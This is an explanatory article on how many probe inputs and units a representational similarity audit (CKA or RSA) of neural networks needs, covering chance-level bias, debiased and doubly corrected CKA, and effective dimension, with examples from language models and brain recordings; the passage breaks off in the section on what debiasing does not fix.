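# How many probe inputs and units a representational similarity audit needs

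## What a representational similarity audit compares

A representational similarity audit compares two neural networks by their internal activity. The auditor runs the same inputs through both networks, records how strongly their units respond, and computes a number for how alike the two patterns are. In a language model, the inputs are prompts and the units are the hidden dimensions of a layer, which are the entries in the list of numbers the layer computes for each token, or piece of text. Developers can use the audit to check whether a new version of a model works differently inside from the old one, and model owners can use it to look for unlicensed copies.

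The scores come from two fields. Neuroscientists compare brain areas, animals and computer models with representational similarity analysis (RSA), while machine-learning researchers mostly use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both scores are prone to error when there are few inputs or units. Neuroscientists have studied those errors closely because an animal will look at only a limited number of pictures, and electrodes record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. An auditor with full access to a language model can read every unit and run as many prompts as the budget allows, so they need to know how many are enough.

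Comparing activity can reveal differences between networks that comparing outputs misses, because two networks can give the same outputs through quite different activity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns activity, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. If two networks give different outputs, their activity must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

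### From activations to a score

For one layer of a network and a set of n probe inputs, the auditor records the activity of q units on each input. This gives the activation matrix, which has n rows and q columns. If the auditor reads every unit, q equals the layer's width d. The matrix is called X for model A and Y for model B. Before comparing them, the auditor centres each matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that a unit that responds equally to every input contributes nothing.

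Subtracting one table from the other doesn't give a meaningful comparison. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two networks share their inputs but have no correspondence between their neurons. Column 7 of X is unrelated to column 7 of Y, and the tables may have different numbers of columns.

RSA avoids the problem by comparing inputs with one another inside each network first. For every pair of inputs i and j, the auditor computes the distance between their two rows, commonly the squared Euclidean distance:

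Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The result for each network is an n-by-n distance table, which neuroscientists call a representational dissimilarity matrix. The two tables have the same row and column labels. In the general form that *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, uses, the auditor lists the n(n − 1)/2 distances below the diagonal of each table and compares the two lists, for instance by their correlation. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method in neuroscience, calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick", which removes any need to match voxels or neurons across systems.

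CKA follows the same plan with dot products in place of distances. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ holds the dot product between the activity patterns of every pair of inputs in model A, and L = YYᵀ does the same for model B. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the score to the comparison of deep networks. Its linear form is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

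where each sum runs over all i and j, including i = j. This is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues also note that the numerator equals the sum of squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, so at no point does the calculation assign a unit a particular partner.

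Suppose an auditor feeds four inputs to two models and reads two units from each. Model A's rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B's rows are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every column already sums to zero. The only difference is that B's first unit responds twice as strongly as A's.

| Inputs compared | Dot product, A | Dot product, B | Squared distance, A | Squared distance, B |
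|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 with itself | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 with itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with 2 | −1 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 with 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Any other pair | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Comparing each input with itself adds 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 to the numerator. The pair of inputs 1 and 2 contributes 4, and the pair of inputs 3 and 4 contributes 1. The matrix lists each pair in both orders, so the pairs add another 10, bringing the numerator to 20. The squared entries sum to 8 for model A and 68 for model B, so the denominator is √544, or about 23.3, and CKA is about 0.86. Doubling all of B's activity would not change the score, because the numerator and denominator would both grow fourfold. The score is below 1 because B stretches one direction but not the other.

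### What the score ignores

Rotating model B's activity by 90 degrees turns (2, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). The two units swap values, with one sign flipped. The cosine between the activation matrices X and Y, which compares them directly, drops from 0.95 to 0. The dot products and distances between B's responses to the inputs don't change, so CKA remains 0.86. Rotating by any other angle or reordering the units also leaves the dot products, distances and CKA unchanged.

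Reordering a network's units doesn't change its CKA score. This is useful because the order of units in a trained network is arbitrary, and an auditor would want to call two networks identical if they differ only in that order. It also helps when someone has a motive to hide a model's origin. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing copied language models, uses CKA partly because a developer can shuffle a stolen model's units without harming the model.

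Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity score should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues report an argument for ignoring every invertible linear transformation, including stretches, because the next layer could undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to such stretches. They also prove that a score that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives every full-rank activation matrix the same value once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. This second objection seems decisive for language models. For example, Zhang and colleagues used 200 prompts on Llama-2-7b, whose layers have 4,096 units.

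A rotation-invariant score discards usable evidence when an auditor compares a model with its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning normally keeps units in their places, so the auditor can match them between the two versions, but the score doesn't use this matching.

### Why results on CKA carry over to RSA

RSA and linear CKA usually give different scores. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that the difference comes down to one step, centring the distance table. Squared distances follow from the Gram matrix of dot products, K, by the rule Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The auditor centres the distance table by subtracting means until every row and every column sums to zero. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along each row, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant along each column, leaving −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor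 of −2 cancels when the auditor takes the cosine between two such tables, so RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and a cosine is exactly linear CKA.

An auditor who takes 0 as the mark of dissimilarity would misread uncentred RSA scores. Williams gives a case of three inputs and two units in which CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest score possible for any three points in a plane.

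Statistical work on one score is therefore also useful for the other. Williams's examples are error bounds on the number of stimuli, which other researchers derived for CKA, and inference methods that neuroscientists developed for RSA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses the same connection to extend its CKA results to centred RSA.

This link between CKA and RSA does not cover the many RSA studies that use Spearman's correlation, which keeps only the rank order of the distances. Williams sets those variants aside as hard to analyse. In the four-input example, CKA is 0.86, the uncentred cosine between distance tables is 0.90, the Pearson correlation between the six distances is 0.56, and Spearman's correlation is 0. Spearman's correlation is so low because inputs 3 and 4 are tied for the farthest pair in model A but are the closest pair in model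 B. A sample size worked out for CKA may therefore not hold for an RSA score based on ranks.

### The sample and what it stands for

The 0.86 describes only four inputs, but an auditor usually wants to learn about all the inputs of interest, such as the traffic that a deployed model receives. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) treats the observed activation matrix as part of a much larger one that nobody observes. The true score is the CKA of the larger matrix, which has a row for every input of interest and a column for every unit. The auditor can only estimate this score, which is not well defined until someone specifies which inputs are of interest.

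Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, treat both the inputs and the units as random draws and split the resulting error in the standard way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the true score and the average estimate over many repetitions of the audit. Variance is the spread of the individual estimates around their own average. Averaging a hundred audits of 200 prompts each would remove most of the variance but none of the bias. In plain CKA, comparing each input with itself pushes the score up, while reading only a small fraction of the units can pull a corrected score down. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA is completely unbiased, so corrections can only make the bias small.

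Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, define variance for representational similarity analysis (RSA) as the variation that would appear if experimenters repeated the study many times with new stimuli. Most of these repeats are never run, so Schütt and colleagues estimate the variance by resampling the stimuli they have.

Reliability depends on both errors and on the purpose of the audit. A score is reliable, for a given number of inputs and units, if its typical total error (the square root of the mean squared error) is much smaller than the difference the auditor needs to detect. With an error of 0.03, an auditor can distinguish 0.2 from 0.8 but not 0.98 from 0.99. The number of prompts an audit needs therefore depends on how small a difference it has to detect.

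One property of the activity itself affects how large the errors are. A layer may have thousands of units and still vary mainly along a few directions. The effective dimension, or participation ratio, measures this from the eigenvalues λ of the centred Gram matrix, each of which gives the amount of variation along one independent direction:

γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective dimension γ equals k when activity spreads evenly over k directions, and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. Both models in the example have two active units. Model A has eigenvalues 2 and 2, so its effective dimension is 2. Model B has eigenvalues 8 and 2, so its effective dimension is 100/68, or about 1.5. Chun and colleagues define γ in the limit of infinitely many inputs, so a value computed from a small sample is an estimate.

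### Three questions for an audit

A similarity score means little unless the auditor knows what score to expect when there is nothing to find. This baseline depends on the audit's purpose.

An auditor may want to know whether two networks organise the same inputs in a similar way at all. The null hypothesis is then that how one network treats an input has no connection to how the other treats it. The auditor can simulate this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each row of X is paired with the wrong row of Y. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the random-pairing baseline as the average score over all such shuffles. This baseline need not be zero. In the four-input example it is about 0.57, so a score of 0.86 is much weaker evidence of similarity than it would be if the baseline were zero.

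Whether one model derives from another is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a suspect model descends from a known reference model, as Code Llama does from Llama 2, or has its own origin, as Mistral does. The null case is an independently trained language model, and such models can score well above the shuffled baseline. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, ran 200 questions through seven pretrained models with no derivation between them and computed CKA with a correction for the finite number of inputs. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. After the researchers reset all seven models to random weights, the average was 0.46. Training on similar text evidently makes models alike, so a score well above the shuffled baseline is weak evidence of copying.

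Developers who compare a new version of a model with the old one already know that the two are related, and usually that they differ. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, observe that a test for any difference between two models will reject every useful update. The relevant baseline is the amount of change that a harmless update would cause, and someone has to decide what counts as harmless. Usama and Qadir measure a minimum for this baseline by running the unchanged model again with its inputs grouped into different batches, which alters the rounding of low-precision arithmetic. Even this changed the substance of 11–21% of responses in open-ended chat. Their minimum applies to outputs, so an audit of activations would need its own, measured at the layer being compared.

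*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses a much looser baseline. It counts a difference as detectable only if it exceeds the difference between networks trained from different random starting points. In the last layer of BERT, an early language model, CKA detected a difference only after the researchers had deleted 97% of the principal components (directions of activity), starting with the smallest. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. This baseline looks far too loose for an update that starts from the old version's weights, since serious damage could go undetected.

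The number of inputs needed depends on these baselines. To show that two networks are related, an auditor has to distinguish the score from its shuffled baseline, and the gap may be wide once there are enough inputs to lower that baseline. To detect a small internal change, the auditor may have to tell 0.99 from 0.98. If the random error shrinks with the square root of n, as it does in many sampling problems, a gap ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many inputs. That estimate is probably too high for nearly identical versions. Xiong and colleagues derive a bound on the variance for an unnormalised measure related to CKA, and the bound tightens as the two representations converge.

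A test for derivation samples models as well as prompts. Scores among unrelated models range from 0.61 to 0.80, mostly because of differences between pairs of models, and adding prompts would not remove that spread. To learn how high an unrelated model can score, an auditor needs to test more unrelated models.

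## How many probe inputs remove chance similarity

Two networks with nothing in common can get a high plain CKA score if the auditor runs only a few inputs through them. In the four-input example, shuffling one model's rows left an average score of 0.57. This chance level falls as the number of inputs n grows, and an auditor can estimate beforehand how many inputs will bring it low enough. A correction from 2007 removes almost all of it, even on small samples.

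### Why unrelated activity looks alike

Suppose each network responds to every input with a pattern of d independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of a pattern with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. The dot product of two different patterns is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving a total of around √d in size. With d = 8,192, a pattern's dot product with itself is about 8,192 and its dot product with any other pattern is typically about 90 in size, so different patterns are almost at right angles.

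Every Gram matrix built from such data therefore has large, nearly equal numbers on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. CKA is the cosine between two of these matrices. In the numerator, the n diagonal products are each about d², while the off-diagonal products have random signs and largely cancel. Nothing cancels in the denominator, because it squares every entry. Each matrix contributes about nd² from its diagonal and n(n − 1)d from the rest, so

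CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n(n − 1)d) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)/d)

For n = 200 and d = 8,192 this gives 0.976. Tang and colleagues got the same figure when they computed plain CKA between two unrelated Gaussian matrices of that size. The diagonal holds 200 of the 40,000 entries in each 200 × 200 Gram matrix but accounts for about 97.6% of the sum of squares.

A diagonal entry records only how strongly a network responds to one input, while the off-diagonal entries record how the network relates different inputs to each other. With n inputs, the off-diagonal entries outnumber the diagonal entries by n − 1 to 1, so adding inputs eventually makes them dominate the score.

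The problem also appears with real language models. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), researchers used plain CKA as a training target to make blocks of GPT-2 Small resemble blocks of the larger GPT-2 Large. The small model's blocks began with random weights, but the score was already 0.98, so training could barely improve it. The researchers plotted the Gram matrix entries for batches of 256 examples and found some values far above the rest, which they identified as the self-similarities.

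### The exact chance level

Real activity is less tidy than independent random numbers. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the chance level that makes no assumption about how the activity is distributed. Averaged over all shuffles of one model's inputs, plain CKA equals

chance level = √(γ̂_A × γ̂_B) / (n − 1)

where γ̂_A and γ̂_B are the sample effective dimensions, meaning the participation ratios computed from the n inputs in the audit.

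The proof averages the entries of model B's centred Gram matrix L over all shuffles. Shuffling moves the diagonal entries among the diagonal positions, so each holds tr(L)/n on average, where the trace tr(L) is the sum of the diagonal. Centring makes all the entries of L sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries sum to −tr(L), and each off-diagonal position holds −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)) on average. Multiplying these averages by the matching entries of K, which also sum to zero, and adding the products gives an average numerator of tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1). Shuffling leaves the denominator unchanged. Each matrix contributes to the denominator the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing its trace by this factor gives √γ̂, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues.

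In the four-input example, the traces are 4 and 10, so the average numerator after shuffling is 40/3, about 13.3. Dividing by the denominator of 23.3 gives 0.57. Shi and colleagues also compared the formula with actual shuffles, using language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. The median error was below 0.1% of the predicted value in every model family.

An auditor who already has the activations can compute the chance level directly from this formula. Planning an audit is harder, because the sample effective dimension itself grows with n. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found that it approximately follows

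1/γ̂ ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/γ

where q is the number of units read and γ is the true effective dimension. The approximation assumes that n, q and γ are large, and that inputs and units do not differ much in their overall strength of response. The smallest of the three numbers has the most influence, so a few inputs can never reveal a high-dimensional representation.

If the auditor reads every unit, the 1/q term drops out. Centring uses up one direction, so n − 1 can replace n. For two networks with the same γ, substituting into the formula of Shi and colleagues gives

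chance level ≈ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)/γ)

This is the random-number result with effective dimension in place of width. To bring the chance level down to some small value ε, the auditor therefore needs

n ≈ 1 + γ(1/ε − 1)

This planning rule is derived from the two published formulas and appears in neither paper. A direct calculation for Gaussian data has n where the rule has n − 1, which changes the required number of inputs by one. If the two networks have different effective dimensions, the chance level is the geometric mean of the values for each network.

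| Effective dimension γ | Inputs for a chance level of 0.10 | Inputs for 0.05 | Inputs for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 191 | 991 |
| 50 | 451 | 951 | 4,951 |
| 500 | 4,501 | 9,501 | 49,501 |

The self-similarities also distort the scores of networks that really are alike. Under the same assumptions, if c is the chance level and s the true score, plain CKA is about c + (1 − c)s. With a chance level of 0.6, true scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would appear as 0.88 and 0.92. The gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, so an auditor can't avoid the distortion by comparing plain scores with one another.

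### Effective dimension matters more than width

Accounts of this bias often describe it in terms of width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call it the "width confounder" and derive a chance level that grows in proportion to d/n. Their derivation assumes that all units vary independently and by the same amount, which would make the effective dimension equal to the width, but in trained language models the effective dimension is much smaller.

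The number of inputs an audit needs depends on the model's effective dimension rather than its width. Shi and colleagues measured Pythia language models of different sizes on 1,024 image captions. From the smallest model to the largest, width grows eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 units, but the largest sample effective dimension in any layer less than doubles, from 91.5 to 166.6. If width determined the sample size, an audit of the largest model would need about 78,000 inputs for a chance level of 0.05, compared with about 3,800 based on its effective dimension.

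The table below extends this to other models. The sample values of γ underestimate the true ones, so the third column corrects them with 1/γ ≈ 1/γ̂ − 1/(n − 1). The last column applies the planning rule to the corrected values.

| Model (parameters) | Largest sample value, 1,024 inputs | Estimated γ | Inputs for a chance level of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 91.5 | 100 | 1,900 |
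| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 166.6 | 199 | 3,800 |
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 billion | 134 | 154 | 2,900 |
| BLOOMZ, 1.7 billion and above | 242–249 | 317–329 | 6,000–6,300 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 202 | 252 | 4,800 |
| OpenLLaMA, 13 billion | 261 | 350 | 6,700 |

Each row describes the layer with the highest effective dimension, so other layers need fewer inputs. The values also depend on preprocessing. Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations and scaled every pattern to the same length. Without clipping, the largest value for the 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA fell from 261 to 178.

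Narrower sets of inputs may need smaller samples. When Tang and colleagues compared 14 language models on 200 questions, unrelated pairs averaged 0.718 on plain CKA and 0.646 after correction for the number of inputs. If plain CKA equals c + (1 − c)s, where c is the chance level and s is the corrected score, then c is about 0.20, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 51. The related pairs, which averaged 0.843 before correction and 0.801 after, give about 53. This is a rough inference from averages, but the agreement is encouraging. An effective dimension of 50 requires 951 inputs, nearly five times the 200 they used.

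Effective dimension can differ even between models with the same architecture. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports it for repeated training runs of a small transformer with 768 dimensions per layer, measured across the tokens of its vocabulary. The average over the first five layers was between 98 and 107 for runs that converged and between 30 and 46 for runs that didn't. In two of the runs that failed to converge, a single layer collapsed, to 2.2 in one and 1.1 in the other. By the planning rule, a converged run would need about 2,000 inputs for a chance level of 0.05, while the layer at 2.2 would need about 43.

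An auditor should therefore estimate the effective dimension from a pilot sample and correct the estimate before using it. If a layer's true effective dimension is 350, a pilot of 200 inputs would give about 127. With 127, the rule would give 2,400 inputs, but the layer needs about 6,650.

The dimensionality paper by Chun and colleagues also provides a correction that doesn't depend on uniform response strengths. It estimates the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio separately, averaging only over combinations in which no input or unit appears twice. The researchers tested it on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 units per layer, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With about a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, which was unavoidable because 48 centred inputs cannot span more than 47 directions. The corrected estimates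 were much steadier as the number of sentences changed. They also showed that the effective dimension rises towards the middle layers and then falls, so a pilot on the last layer alone could lead to too small a sample for the middle layers.

### What shuffled brain recordings reveal

Chance similarity is a bigger practical problem in neuroscience, where recordings often have more measurement channels than stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) first compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

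For two random matrices, the first with 1,024 columns, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives plain CKA scores of about 0.07 when the second has 10 columns, 0.50 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000. The score levels off at 0.71 because the first matrix stays at 1,024 columns. Plain CKA gets close to its maximum of 1 only when both matrices have many more columns than there are inputs.

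Murphy and colleagues then compared the layers of two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. One set of recordings came from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. It covered 720 images, and the average size of the brain areas ranged from about 110 to 1,000 voxels. The other set came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and covered 1,854 images with 39 sensors. For each comparison, the researchers ran one control that replaced the recordings with random numbers and another that shuffled the real recordings so that each was paired with the wrong image.

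Plain CKA was high for the random numbers. It rose from layer to layer in both networks for the real recordings, but the shuffled recordings produced the same rise, so the rise can't be taken as a finding about the brain. The correctly paired fMRI data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data, and the correctly paired MEG data scored no higher. Debiased CKA was zero for both the random numbers and the shuffled recordings, slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI, and zero for correctly paired MEG.

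Debiasing also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas of the brain resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the images, the score for the primary visual cortex declined steadily, while the score for an area that had shown no similarity after debiasing did not change.

Shuffled recordings scored lower than random numbers, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that plain CKA responds partly to a general pattern typical of brain data. The later formula from Shi and colleagues allows a simpler explanation. For a given number of inputs, the average shuffled score depends only on the two effective dimensions. Voxels in a real recording are correlated, so the recording has a lower effective dimension than random numbers and a lower chance level. Murphy and colleagues also found no difference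 between ordinary random numbers and random numbers matched to each voxel's mean and standard deviation. This fits the simpler explanation, because the matched numbers still lacked the correlations between voxels.

### Removing the self-comparisons

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, derived the correction while working on how to choose useful variables from a dataset. They were estimating the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the numerator of CKA expressed as an average. For uncentred Gram matrices K and L it is

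HSIC = average of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + average of KᵢⱼLₖₘ − 2 × average of KᵢⱼLᵢₖ

where i, j, k and m are different inputs. The last two averages do the work of centring. Plain CKA in effect includes combinations in which the same input appears more than once, and these bring in the self-similarities. Song and colleagues average only over combinations of distinct inputs, and prove that the resulting estimate of HSIC is unbiased for any number of inputs from four upwards.

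Going through every set of four inputs would be slow, but a few totals are enough. The auditor sets both diagonals to zero and computes T, the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all entries. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the row sums of the two matrices, R and S the totals of all their entries, and P the sum of rᵢsᵢ over all inputs. The sum over distinct pairs is T. The sum over distinct triples is P − T, since P also includes the cases where j and k coincide. The sum over distinct sets of four is RS − 4P + 2T, for the same kind of reason. Dividing each sum by its number of combinations and collecting terms gives

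H(K, L) = [T + RS/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2P/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Debiased CKA is then H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). Unlike plain CKA, it can be negative. For unrelated networks it should average zero, with sampling noise making some values negative.

Deleting the diagonals of centred Gram matrices does not remove all chance similarity because, as Chun and colleagues note in their work on CKA, centring also introduces bias. Subtracting the average pattern makes different inputs slightly negatively related on average. With 200 inputs and 8,192 random units, the off-diagonal entries of a centred Gram matrix average about −41 in both networks, so their products are positive on average and raise the score. Deleting the diagonals alone would leave a chance level of about 0.17. With the full correction, Tang and colleagues found that the score for their random matrices fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

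Two other results support the correction. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding random noise to language-model representations raised plain CKA. The chance-level formula predicts this rise because noise spreads activity over more directions. Debiased CKA did not rise in the same way. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased scores of at most 0.00054 after shuffling, using 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units.

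### How few inputs can establish a relation

Debiasing removes the average chance score, but individual shuffles still scatter around zero. Shi and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of debiased CKA over all shuffles is exactly

√(2 / (n(n − 3)))

Neither width nor effective dimension appears in this formula. The table compares it with the chance level of plain CKA.

| Inputs n | Plain CKA by chance, γ = 50 | Plain CKA by chance, γ = 500 | Debiased CKA by chance, mean ± standard deviation |
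|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0 ± 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0 ± 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0 ± 0.0014 |

The four-input example is small enough to check by hand. Its debiased score is 1, up from 0.86 on plain CKA, even though the two models differ. Of the 24 possible shuffles, a third give 1 and the rest give −0.5. These scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, matching the formula. A debiased score of 1 from four inputs is therefore very weak evidence that two models are similar.

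The standard deviation alone doesn't give a safe cut-off, because the scores need not follow a bell curve. If one direction dominates the activity in both networks, a few shuffles score much higher than the rest. In theory, 1% of shuffles then score above about 5.6/n, which is four standard deviations, or 0.028 for 200 inputs. An auditor can find the cut-off for their own data by shuffling it many times, as in permutation calibration. This is worth doing because the 0.00054 found with 25,000 inputs is over nine times the standard deviation that the formula gives, though it is far too small to affect an audit.

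It takes few inputs to show that two language models are related at all. The least similar of the seven unrelated models that Tang and colleagues compared had a debiased score of 0.61. With only 50 inputs, the 1% cut-off would be around 0.11. Detecting a weaker relation, with a true score of 0.1, would take perhaps 100 inputs or more, to allow for error in the score itself. With plain CKA and an effective dimension of 350, the chance level would still be above 0.6 at 200 inputs.

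For an auditor, though, this is a very easy test to pass. Tang and colleagues' models averaged 0.46 even with random weights.

The correction also relies on the inputs being drawn independently. Suppose an auditor writes 100 prompts and adds nine close paraphrases of each, for 1,000 in total. If both networks represent paraphrases almost identically, the dot product between two paraphrases is almost as large as a self-similarity, but debiasing doesn't remove it because it is off the diagonal. With an effective dimension of 50, two networks whose only similarity was in how they grouped paraphrases would get a debiased score of about 0.31. Shuffling individual prompts would not expose the problem, because it breaks up the groups. The auditor would have to shuffle whole groups of paraphrases, or keep only one prompt from each group.

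Nor does debiasing correct the underestimate that comes from reading only a small fraction of a layer's units.

A sample large enough to rule out chance may be far too small to measure how similar two networks are. When two networks are unrelated, the spread of debiased CKA shrinks roughly as 1/n. Song and colleagues prove that the error of their HSIC estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but their bound is loose. For 200 inputs and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 1.09 on similarity values that they cap at 1.

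## How many units keep similarity from being underestimated

Reading too few units makes similar networks look different, unlike using too few probe inputs, which makes unrelated networks look alike. Debiasing doesn't prevent the error from too few units, because it drops each input's comparison with itself but keeps each unit's comparison with itself. For example, if an auditor read 200 randomly chosen units from each of two identical networks with an effective dimension of 300, debiased CKA would be about 0.40 instead of 1.

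### Units compared with themselves

CKA's numerator sums squared dot products between model A's units and model B's, and its denominator sums them within each model. The within-model sums include each unit's comparison with itself, which is always a perfect match. Two separately sampled sets of units have no such matches between them, so the self-matches enlarge only the denominator and lower the score.

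Suppose every unit has variance 1 across the inputs. A unit's squared covariance with itself is then 1, and the average for two different units is 1/γ, because units covary less when activity spreads over more directions. If the auditor reads q units, pairing each unit with itself adds q to that model's part of the denominator, and the q(q − 1) pairings of different units add q(q − 1)/γ. If all q² pairings were between different units, they would add q²/γ. The total is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + (γ − 1)/q.

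With γ = 300 and q = 200, the self-matches add 200 and the other pairings add about 133. The total should have been 133, so it is about 2.5 times too large. The denominator multiplies the two models' totals and takes the square root, which leads to the approximation that Chun and colleagues give for the average debiased score:

debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ_A − 1)/q_A) × (1 + (γ_B − 1)/q_B))

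The approximation assumes the units are random draws from a very large population and all vary by the same amount. The loss is a fixed proportion of the true score, however similar the networks are.

To keep the loss below a share ε when both networks have the same γ and the auditor samples both, the formula requires

q ≈ (γ − 1)(1/ε − 1)

This is almost the same as the planning rule for probe inputs. For a 5% loss, it requires 19 units for each effective dimension beyond the first. If the auditor records every unit in one network, only the other network contributes to the loss, and about 9.3 units per dimension are enough.

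| Effective dimension γ | Score of identical networks, 100 units each | Score of identical networks, 1,000 units each | Units for a 5% loss, both sampled | Units for a 5% loss, one fully read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 170 | 85 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 930 | 455 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 5,680 | 2,770 |

### Correcting for inputs and units together

Chun and colleagues' remedy extends the idea behind debiasing from inputs to units. Their doubly corrected CKA averages only over combinations in which all the inputs are distinct and so are the two units. For two separate networks, the numerator is the same as in debiased CKA. In the denominator, the auditor subtracts the matched-unit terms and divides by q(q − 1) instead of q².

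Chun and colleagues tested the correction on simulated populations with a true CKA of 1. Debiased scores followed the shrinkage formula, while doubly corrected scores stayed close to 1 even with few neurons.

The score still has a bias of order 1/n + 1/q. Each of the three averages that make up the score is unbiased, but their ratio isn't, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. If an auditor can repeat the measurement N times with fresh inputs and units, Chun and colleagues recommend averaging the numerators and denominators first and dividing once at the end. This reduces the bias by a factor of N, which averaging the N finished scores would not do. A noisy estimate from a small sample can also exceed 1.

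### Tests on the visual cortex of monkeys

The true score is rarely known for real recordings, so Chun and colleagues compared a brain area with itself. They used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed photographs of objects, with 1,046 electrodes in one animal and 960 in the other. The electrodes covered V1 (an early stage of visual processing), V4, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage that responds to the kind of object in view.

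The researchers drew two non-overlapping sets of electrodes from the same area of the same animal. Both sample the same population, so the true CKA is 1 on average. Plain and debiased CKA fell well short of 1 and changed with the number of electrodes. The two gave similar values because, with 2,000 images, the error from the inputs was already small. Doubly corrected CKA came close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

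Chun and colleagues then compared the same area across the two animals. Doubly corrected scores fell from around 0.6 for V1 to around 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT, and they changed little with the number of electrodes. Uncorrected scores could not have established this decline in similarity, because they would also fall if the later areas had a higher effective dimension.

The scores between animals also give a standard for judging artificial networks. When the researchers compared the three areas with two image-recognition networks, the best score was lower for IT than for V1. But the two monkeys also resembled each other less in IT, and relative to the agreement between animals, the networks fitted all three areas about equally well. For V4 and IT, debiased CKA was still changing even with every available electrode.

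Chun and colleagues also tested whether V1 represents object categories differently from one another. Debiased CKA between categories was low, which suggested that it does, but doubly corrected CKA was close to 1. The apparent difference came from having too few electrodes.

### What debiasing does not fix

Chun and colleagues disagree with Murphy and colleagues about what debiasing achieves. Murphy and colleagues presented debiasing as a solution to CKA's sensitivity to the ratio of features to samples, because it brought the scores of random and shuffled data to zero.

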